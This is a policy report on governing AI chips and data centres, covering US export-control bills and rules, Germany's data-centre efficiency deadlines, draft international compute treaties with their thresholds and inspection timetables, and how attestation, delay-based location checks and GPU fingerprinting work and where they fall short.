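The cost of ping-based checks looks modest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that such checks would be the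 cheapest of the main options.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. A little over $2 million a year would not pay for many inspectors, so companies would probably have to do most of the checking themselves.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location verification to chips could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on them. Supporters answer that a timing check only establishes a chip's maximum distance from a server and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, adds that the bill mandates no particular technology and that operators of data centres cut off from the internet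 could rely on audits. The June text also cannot be read as directing Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. These answers address the security of the chip better than the security of the records. Commerce could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which foreign intelligence services would very much want to obtain.

Opponents also fear that buyers will go elsewhere. The trade group ITI (2025) warned Congress that Chinese chip makers could advertise their products as "tracking-free". A former congressman points to satellites as a precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as free of those rules. He also notes that Huawei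 shipped 572,000 AI accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case is a warning, but it is only loosely comparable to the Act. The 1998 law made satellites harder to buy, while a tracked chip would remain as available as before and might become easier to export. Foreign firms could also build a competitive satellite without American parts. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind American chip makers in quality and scale, and Huawei's 2026 figure covers only sales at home, so it is weak evidence of whether a buyer in Indonesia would switch. The bill addresses the risk with a waiver. Commerce could suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and it had found its other export powers insufficient against untracked foreign chips. It would first have to give Congress 30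 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

Some critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits need only be "periodic". A smuggler who knows the date can move chips back into the building before the auditor arrives. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice to prevent similar evasion. Commerce could fix this by requiring random visits in its regulations, since nothing in the June text prevents them.

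Beijing also objects to tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and that both were a bad idea. Transformer links the Chinese concerns to the proposed tracking law, though neither the law nor timing checks need backdoors or kill switches. A year later, when senators moved to put the three chip bills into the defence package, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

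China's security concern has some basis, although China also has an obvious interest in discrediting a measure against smuggling into the country. Any chip exported there legally would need a mechanism too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. A Chinese company would have to trust firmware ordered by its government's main rival. An international standard would face the same objection from every state that doesn't make its own chips.

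### Export licences and the end of the validated end-user programme

While Congress debated tracking, Commerce tightened licensing with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule requires licences for five countries where Commerce considers the risk of diversion unacceptable (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Commerce can add more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

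The rule's other main part, on renting capacity to Chinese companies, also covers customers from other countries under a US arms embargo. Commerce sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it roughly 15,800 units. Linked data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper.

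The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving such customers have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

This part of the rule comes closest to regulating chips already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts renting installed chips to restricted customers above the threshold, it needs authorisation even though the chips haven't moved. Exporters must warn buyers of this. Commerce also expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't supply this information, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. Because these checks cover customers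 and paperwork, an operator could pass them without proving how many chips it has.

Until November, another US programme did collect information about the chips. Commerce created the Data Center Validated End-User programme in 2024 so that approved foreign data centres could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to report regularly on their inventories and customers and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The November rule removed this authorisation along with the Biden administration's wider framework for chip exports, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The programme is still a useful model for a chip agreement because it offered operators faster deliveries in exchange for this oversight. Some host countries may also start collecting this information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade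 minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

Commerce's quickest penalty is to put a company on the Entity List, after which anyone exporting American technology to that company needs a licence. On 23 November 2026, Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, and six other Southeast Asian firms. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The listing came about a year later, and a smuggler can move many chips in that time. Lawmakers complained about the delay, while Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

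### Germany's separate dates for new and existing data centres

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets separate deadlines for old and new equipment, as a phased chip standard would, although it is unrelated to AI policy. It applies to data centres with a power connection of at least 300 kilowatts, enough for roughly 300 H100s. It limits their power usage effectiveness, which is the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. If a site's computers draw 10 megawatts and its cooling and other systems draw another 5, its power usage effectiveness is 1.5.

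As passed in 2023, the law requires data centres that opened before 1 July 2026 to average 1.5 or less from 1 July 2027, and 1.3 or less from 1 July 2030. Those that open later must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. These newer centres must also reuse at least 10% of their energy, for example by heating homes, or 20% if they open from July 2028. The older site in the example could keep its 5 megawatts of overhead until 2030 and would then have to cut it to 3, while a new site could have only 2.

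Owners of existing sites therefore got more than three and a half years' notice of the first limit and a permanently easier target. They can also choose how to meet it, for example by replacing the chillers or running the halls warmer. A chip standard could use the same two-step deadline for old equipment, but it probably couldn't leave the choice of method open, because regulators have no measure of chip security as simple as an energy ratio, which they can work out from two meter readings.

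The penalty is weak, with fines capped at €100,000, less than the price of one new eight-GPU server. The deadlines may not last, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the law back to what EU rules require.

The German law is the only one of these measures with a dated technical requirement for equipment already in use.

| Measure | New or existing equipment | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
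|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text, not yet law) | Chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad after the rule takes effect | Final rule within one year of enactment; possible upgrades later | Companies, auditors and Commerce | Export-control fines and prison terms |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Chips at some overseas cloud providers, probably including installed ones | None reported | Nvidia, with data for Commerce audits | None reported; Nvidia could stop supply |
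| Commerce licences for five countries | New shipments and transfers | In force since 19 November 2026 | Exporters and Commerce | Export-control penalties; Entity List |
| Commerce rule on remote access | New shipments, and installed chips whose use changes | 17 February 2027 for existing providers | Exporters, data centres and Commerce | Export-control penalties; loss of future shipments |
| German Energy Efficiency Act (as passed in 2023) | Both, with separate limits | Existing sites: July 2027 and July 2030. New sites: two years after opening | Federal authorities, using operators' annual reports | Fines of up to €100,000 |

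## What could an international standard require at each phase?

Governments have begun to discuss common rules for AI, but they have agreed on none for chips or data centres. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* describes António Guterres's appeal for a global framework. Britain plans to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent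 checks when it chairs the G20 in 2027, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Detailed standards exist only in researchers' drafts. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expects superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. States with milder aims could use its procedures for declaring and inspecting chips without adopting the halt. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

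### Requirements in order of readiness

A declaration is the easiest requirement to start with, because owners can make one without changing any equipment. Under the Scher draft, each state would submit a register of its larger clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of chips, how they are linked, and their serial numbers where available. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off working chips as scrap. Koopmanschap and Barten find a register of chip locations in at least six of the eight proposals they survey.

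Gathering chips into monitored sites is more disruptive, and only the Scher draft requires it. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, if their operators added cameras, access controls and other protection against tampering or theft. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within about 12 hours. Operators would try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, which makes it easier to check what the AI chips are doing.

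The register should include network layout because it affects what a site can do. With 2025 methods, running a finished model doesn't need the fast links that training does. Inspectors could therefore require slower links at a site that claims only to run models, without altering any chips.

Location reports and attestation depend on what software the chips can run. The Scher draft would require location-tracking firmware from the first day on any chip that receives a performance or security update. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an owner can avoid this by declining the update. At first, the requirement would work mainly on commercial operators who need the manufacturer's support, and hardly at all on a government running a secret project.

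Monitoring devices and built-in safeguards come last because engineers still have to develop versions that can withstand a determined government. Until then, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose chips that enforce a cap on operations or need a renewable licence to run, but concede that such hardware is not ready to deploy. A rule requiring data centres to buy only chips with these features can't take effect until manufacturers sell them. The proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey partly reflect this order, as seven of the eight include on-site inspectors while only four include on-chip verification mechanisms.

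### The Scher draft's stages and deadlines

Scher and colleagues set out a political sequence of six stages, without dates. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, start tracking chips and share limited data. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on data-centre locations and capacity, and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check what chips are doing, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

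Once the agreement was in force, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to supervised review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. The weights of many such models are already public and can't be recalled, but states could still stop large modifications.

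The draft covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. An owner outside the monitoring system could therefore exceed the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Two standard eight-chip servers fall just outside the rule, and adding a third in the same building brings all three under it. Chips in different buildings count together if they work on the same job or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.

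The draft contains two incompatible deadlines for bringing these clusters under monitoring. Its main text gives states 120 days to find all of them and gather them into declared sites. An appendix instead sets deadlines by size:

| Capacity of cluster | Deadline after the agreement takes effect |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
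| More than 16 | Two years |

A cluster of 50 H100s would have 120 days under the main text and two years under the appendix. The appendix's deadline looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. Starting with the largest sites also makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break the training limits fastest. However, Scher and colleagues note that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

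"Day 1" is also less abrupt than it sounds, because the appendix assumes that governments have already located their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, trained inspectors and prepared places to receive relocated chips. Most of the work would have to happen before the agreement took effect, when no state was yet obliged to do it.

### How far the proposed thresholds differ

Many proposals use a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals published since 2023, recommends a treaty based on one. But the proposed thresholds vary by a factor of a thousand. The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, with speeds converted at about 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100.

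| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring for speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | No limit | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ a second (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ a second (100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ a second (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ a second (1,000 H100s) |
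| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | None given | None given |

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. Its limits on training and speed reinforce each other. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, a site running at the maximum speed would need more than three years to reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations, so a government could enforce most of the training ban just by keeping sites small. The same site would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, so enforcing that limit would require monitoring what the chips do.

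Two entries in Koopmanschap and Barten's table need qualifying. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives 10²⁰ operations a second as an example of a limit on running an AI system, not on the size of a data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a figure often cited in regulatory proposals, but they describe crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which is weaker than the outright cap in the table.

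*Taking control* (2023) proposed the 10²⁴ limit as a global cap and described it as roughly the scale of ChatGPT. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. They deliberately chose a limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. For a hardware standard, the size at which a site must register matters more, and it ranges from 16 to about 1,000 H100s.

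### Whether a deadline follows the chip or the site

A deadline can depend on when a manufacturer made a chip, when an owner installed it, or how large the site is. Suppose an agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028, when a data centre has 15,000 accelerators running and another 5,000, made in 2027, still in boxes. Each is equal to one H100. A rule for chips made from 2028 would cover none of them. A rule for chips installed from 2028 would cover the 5,000 in boxes, and a rule for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover all 20,000.

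Manufacture dates are the hardest to falsify, because the chip maker has its own production records. But a rule based on them gives buyers a reason to stockpile old chips before it begins. A rule based on installation dates removes that incentive, but the owner holds most of the evidence and could claim to have installed the chips earlier. The treaty would also have to say whether moving a chip to another building counts as installing it again. A rule based on cluster size covers the most capacity with the fewest inspections, but it encourages owners to split up their clusters. The Scher draft forbids such splitting, and its rule on linked buildings makes it harder to split a cluster only on paper.

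These choices suit different requirements. Declaration and inspection can apply to chips of any age, and could sensibly depend on site size. Requirements for built-in safeguards should depend on manufacture date, since an owner can't add them to a finished chip. Installation date could be a useful backstop. For example, the standard could ban installing chips without safeguards from a year after manufacturers had to stop making such chips.

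### Who certifies compliance

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies. Each country would license data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre chips. To keep a licence, an operator would have to account for every such chip it bought, protect models from theft, report customers who train frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed developers. The organisation would check whether each country had put these rules into law and could enforce them. Certified countries could refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified ones.

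Trager and colleagues draw on aviation and finance for their proposal. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses whether a country has rules in place and whether they work in practice. Trager and colleagues would also let a small country ask the AI organisation to inspect firms on its behalf, so that it wouldn't need to build its own technical agency.

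This arrangement suits a government that wants its companies to comply. It is much weaker when the government itself might be hiding a cluster, because the certificate then depends largely on the suspect's own regulator. Trager and colleagues cite a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that a sign saying a lift had been inspected might be less credible if the building's owner had done the inspecting. Certification by outsiders can fail too, as the surveys of the *Erika* did. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of concealing chips, so both would send inspectors and use their own intelligence services. A standard could have national regulators certify smaller sites and foreign inspectors visit the largest.

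### Updating the rules and starting the next phase

A treaty's technical numbers will probably need to change long before its members are ready to negotiate a new treaty. States can put these numbers in annexes that a smaller body revises. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the Scher text, a conference of all members revises the annexes on the recommendation of a 15-seat council. In the later version, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes, and either government can veto them. The two governments can also amend the treaty itself without a vote of the other members.

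Both versions let the head of the technical body change training limits or the size of covered clusters immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Thirty days is long enough to halt a training run but far too short to refit a data centre, so the power suits limits on use better than requirements for equipment. Under the two-member council, either government could let a tighter limit lapse by withholding approval.

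Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel review thresholds regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without returning to the full Parliament. The panel could run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model matched earlier performance with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

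The drafts are vaguer about what should start each new phase. Scher and colleagues expect states to take more demanding steps as political will grows, so operators would have no date to plan for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes five phases in the order institutions could build them. Governments would start by testing models and agreeing on safeguards, and end with trial audits of data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

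A calendar date is clearer, but setting one before anyone has approved the equipment would repeat the trouble with ballast-water systems. The treaty could instead give owners a fixed number of months to fit a device after inspectors approve it. Owners might then try to delay approval. They would have a strong reason not to under a rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, which requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

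### An illustrative timetable for one site

The timetable below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It covers the 20,000-chip site from the earlier example, which has 2,500 eight-chip servers, counting those still in boxes. Two of the deadlines come from the Scher draft, and the dates for the later requirements are assumptions. The timetable also assumes that inspectors approve a monitoring device by January 2029.

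| Date | What the operator must do | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Declare the site, admit inspectors and stop moving chips without approval | Scher draft's Day 1 for sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| 30 April 2028 | Register all 20,000 chips and their network links, then update the register every 90 days | Scher draft's 120-day limit |
| 1 July 2028 | Finish installing cameras, access controls and tamper-evident seals | Assumed |
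| 1 January 2029 | Run firmware that reports location and proves identity, on chips that support it | Assumed |
| January 2029 to March 2030 | Fit monitoring devices to 500 servers a quarter | Assumed |
| 1 January 2030 | Buy only chips with built-in safeguards | Assumed |
| 1 January 2032 | Switch off any chips that still do not comply | Assumed |

At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, this site could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so inspectors would need to be there on the first day. They would also have to stay, because the site would lack a complete set of monitoring devices for more than two years. If the device were approved a year late, fitting would run until March 2031, only nine months before the final deadline. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of about 10,000 H100s, so the site would be twice the legal size whatever devices its operator installed.

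### Objections and replies

Many governments will object to foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds. Belfield notes that Soviet resistance to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but its early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and its model agreement on broader inspections came thirteen years after its founding. This history shows that states can come to accept intrusive inspection, but gives little reason to expect them to accept it on Day 1 unless something had badly frightened them.

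Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and randomly chosen chips or racks, and checking them only for tampering. Such sampling can work well. If the operator of the 2,500-server site had tampered with 25 servers, a random check of 250 would find at least one of them about 93% of the time. If it had tampered with only two, the chance would fall to 19%, but two servers hold 16 chips, a number anyone could run without monitoring under the Scher draft.

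Checking what the chips compute exposes much more. The earlier version of the Scher draft would keep information about a declared training run inside the international agency unless the run broke the treaty. The later version would share it with the United States and China, so a French or Korean developer would be disclosing its plans to the governments of its main competitors. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they read. Trager and colleagues would reduce the exposure by leaving inspection to each developer's own government, though this would give everyone else weaker assurance.

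A third complaint is that the system would concentrate power. Under the Scher draft, two governments could rewrite the rules for every member, and the approved verification methods include remote switches for disabling chips. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China already dominate AI, that no agreement can work without both, and that a small council can act quickly. These points justify giving the two countries a veto, but not excluding everyone else from decisions. The earlier version shows an alternative, with ten of its 15 council seats open to election. Trager and colleagues mention another model, the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time.

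The standard could also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, the 16-H100 limit would have to drop to about five H100s after one year and less than one after three years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. This is probably its most controversial provision, and one many states would reject. Requirements for what a chip contains would become outdated more slowly than limits on cluster size, because they don't depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

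## How does hardware-based verification work, and how far can it be trusted?

An inspector can't open every server in a data centre with 20,000 chips, so most proposals for a chip standard rely partly on functions built into the chips. These functions can show which device is replying, roughly where it is and, in more ambitious designs, what it has computed. Some already exist because cloud customers want to check a distant machine before sending it confidential data. They would need to be more secure under a treaty, because the person who has the chip might try to defeat the check.

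### Attestation

In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signature, but producing one requires the secret key. Nvidia's key is on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that this makes the key very small and difficult to remove.

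When the chip starts, a function called secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and refuses to load anything else. The chip also computes a hash of each firmware component, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The check then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs the report with its secret key.
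3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. It also looks for the new random number, which rules out a recording of an old reply.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with the manufacturer's signed list of genuine firmware.

doflink's *cgpu-attest*, a software toolkit, automates this kind of check for H100s, H200s and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a GPU together with the virtual machine using it. For systems with several GPUs, NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a version that also covers the switches between them and confirms that the links match an expected layout. Something similar might one day help inspectors check the network layouts that the Scher draft would have states register, although a large cluster has far more links than one server.

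A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's key was switched on and reachable after the verifier sent the challenge, and that it had loaded the listed firmware. The inspector in the earlier example, who received 9,600 replies from 10,000 declared chips, would know that 9,600 keys were in use. The replies alone wouldn't show whether the chips were in that building, who was using them or what programs they were running.

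They would also show only that the firmware was the version the manufacturer had approved, not that it was any good. In a treaty between rivals, that makes the manufacturer's approval a political question. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's signing key and let an agreed verifier approve firmware instead.

### Delay-based location verification

A verifier can estimate where a chip is by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum but only about 200 km in optical fibre. If a reply arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

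The chip is usually much closer than this limit. Routers and switches add delay, and cables rarely follow a straight line. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York. The cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travelled 11,050 km, passing through Stockholm twice.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km, which rules out even Singapore. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't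 prove smuggling.

The trusted servers, known as landmarks, must be at known locations. Each landmark's measurements place the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs chip-security technology, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that authenticated network connections can show whether pings are correct.

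An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, since congestion can only slow a reply down. Officials would look for a consistent pattern over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious. Most GPUs can't run the network protocol, so the server's ordinary processor would pass messages to and from them. The design must make sure that this processor can't sign on the GPU's behalf.

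Landmarks can also time signals to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks. This gives much tighter estimates than those based on the speed of light in fibre, but it assumes that the chip's traffic takes ordinary routes. An evader with unusually fast private links could make a chip appear closer than it is. Using the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this completely, but it turns the 1,000 km limit into 1,500 km. Based on limited experiments with real network data, IAPS expects that such a strict rule would often fail to confirm chips that really were nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

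Satellite positioning is precise to about 3 metres, but researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing around $200, and the signals have trouble reaching chips inside a data centre. For these reasons, IAPS prefers timing, although it is precise only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

The best recent test of that precision is in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). They rented a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and timed replies to 169 measurement points around the world. One point gave a physically impossible result, probably because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The other 168 put the machine within 44 km of its claimed location and ruled out 11 false locations. For an older V100 GPU, whose nearest measurement point was farther away, the distance was 270 km. In a separate test of a machine in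 Sofia with fewer measurement points, the smallest circle known to contain the machine had a radius of 3,168 km, and timing alone couldn't rule out Reykjavik.

These results show how much the method depends on nearby landmarks. They are weaker evidence of how well it resists cheating, because Alpay and Alpay tested ordinary rented machines whose hosts had no apparent reason to disguise their location. The B200 measurement also timed the host computer's network port rather than the GPU, so it located the GPU only if the GPU was inside that server.

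### The H100 prototype and its costs

Researchers have already demonstrated a version of delay-based checking on H100s, though *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes it as rudimentary. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so most of the machines for a full network could probably be rented. Some companies already track their own chips. In 2025, two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company was tracking the chips in its data centres for security reasons.

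Avellar and Grunewald use the same cost estimates as Transformer, under $1 million for firmware and up to $12.5 million a year for servers. They attribute both to the 2024 IAPS paper, but that paper's main estimate is lower, at under $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. The lower figure may be for a smaller network, perhaps concentrated around a few borders. The difference hardly affects the decision, because even $12.5 million a year, spread over a million exported chips, is $12.50 per chip, and each chip costs roughly $30,000. Investigating suspicious results would cost extra, and neither estimate seems to include it.

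The larger weakness is that a chip can't reply when it's switched off, disconnected or in a shipping container. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the system would miss any diversion between export and installation, which is when smugglers usually act. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth to two-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity was not yet in service at the end of 2025. A timing check then would have received no reply from those chips, even if every working chip had taken part.

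A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because the chip may be broken, awaiting installation or in another country. A register can make missing replies more informative. If every exported chip had to reply from its declared site within, say, 90 days of shipment, officials would have a list of overdue chips to investigate, though they still wouldn't know where those chips were.

### Identifying a chip without its key

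Attestation and timing both depend on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, another machine in the right place could answer correctly while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to remove this dependence by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences.

Their program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to update a shared counter. It records the order in which they reach the counter as a fingerprint, because that order varies slightly between chips of the same model. Changing a number called the seed changes the race and therefore the fingerprint, so an owner can't simply send back an old one. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. An inspector would later choose one of those seeds that hadn't been used since and compare the new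 fingerprint with the record.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. Using a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they took two runs and kept the better match, they made no errors, though with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%.

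These are good results for a first experiment, but at a 1.2% error rate, checking every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre once would misidentify about 120 of them. The real number would probably be higher, because a larger register contains more fingerprints that resemble each other. To allow weekly checks for five years, the manufacturer would also have to record eight runs for each of 260 seeds, which would occupy every chip for about 100 minutes before sale.

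Speed is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1% is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. An inspector therefore couldn't use the reply that identifies the chip to get a useful estimate of its distance. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could hide extra distance in this variation, or gain time by making the program run faster. They also haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that nobody could imitate a chip well enough to fool the test.

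Alpay and Alpay tested the stability of a different kind of fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. They measured it about once a minute for six hours while the chip ran at full load, and it barely changed. They could also tell two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products with different numbers of processing units. The experiment didn't test whether the method can distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, which an inspector needs to do.

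### Knowing where a chip is and knowing what it computes

A location check doesn't show what a chip is being used for. That is an advantage for an export rule, since officials only need to know whether the chip has left the country. But a location check alone can't verify a limit on training, because every chip in a data centre could be at its declared address, running approved firmware, and still be training a model that the agreement forbids. The check also wouldn't reveal whether a customer in another country was renting the chips.

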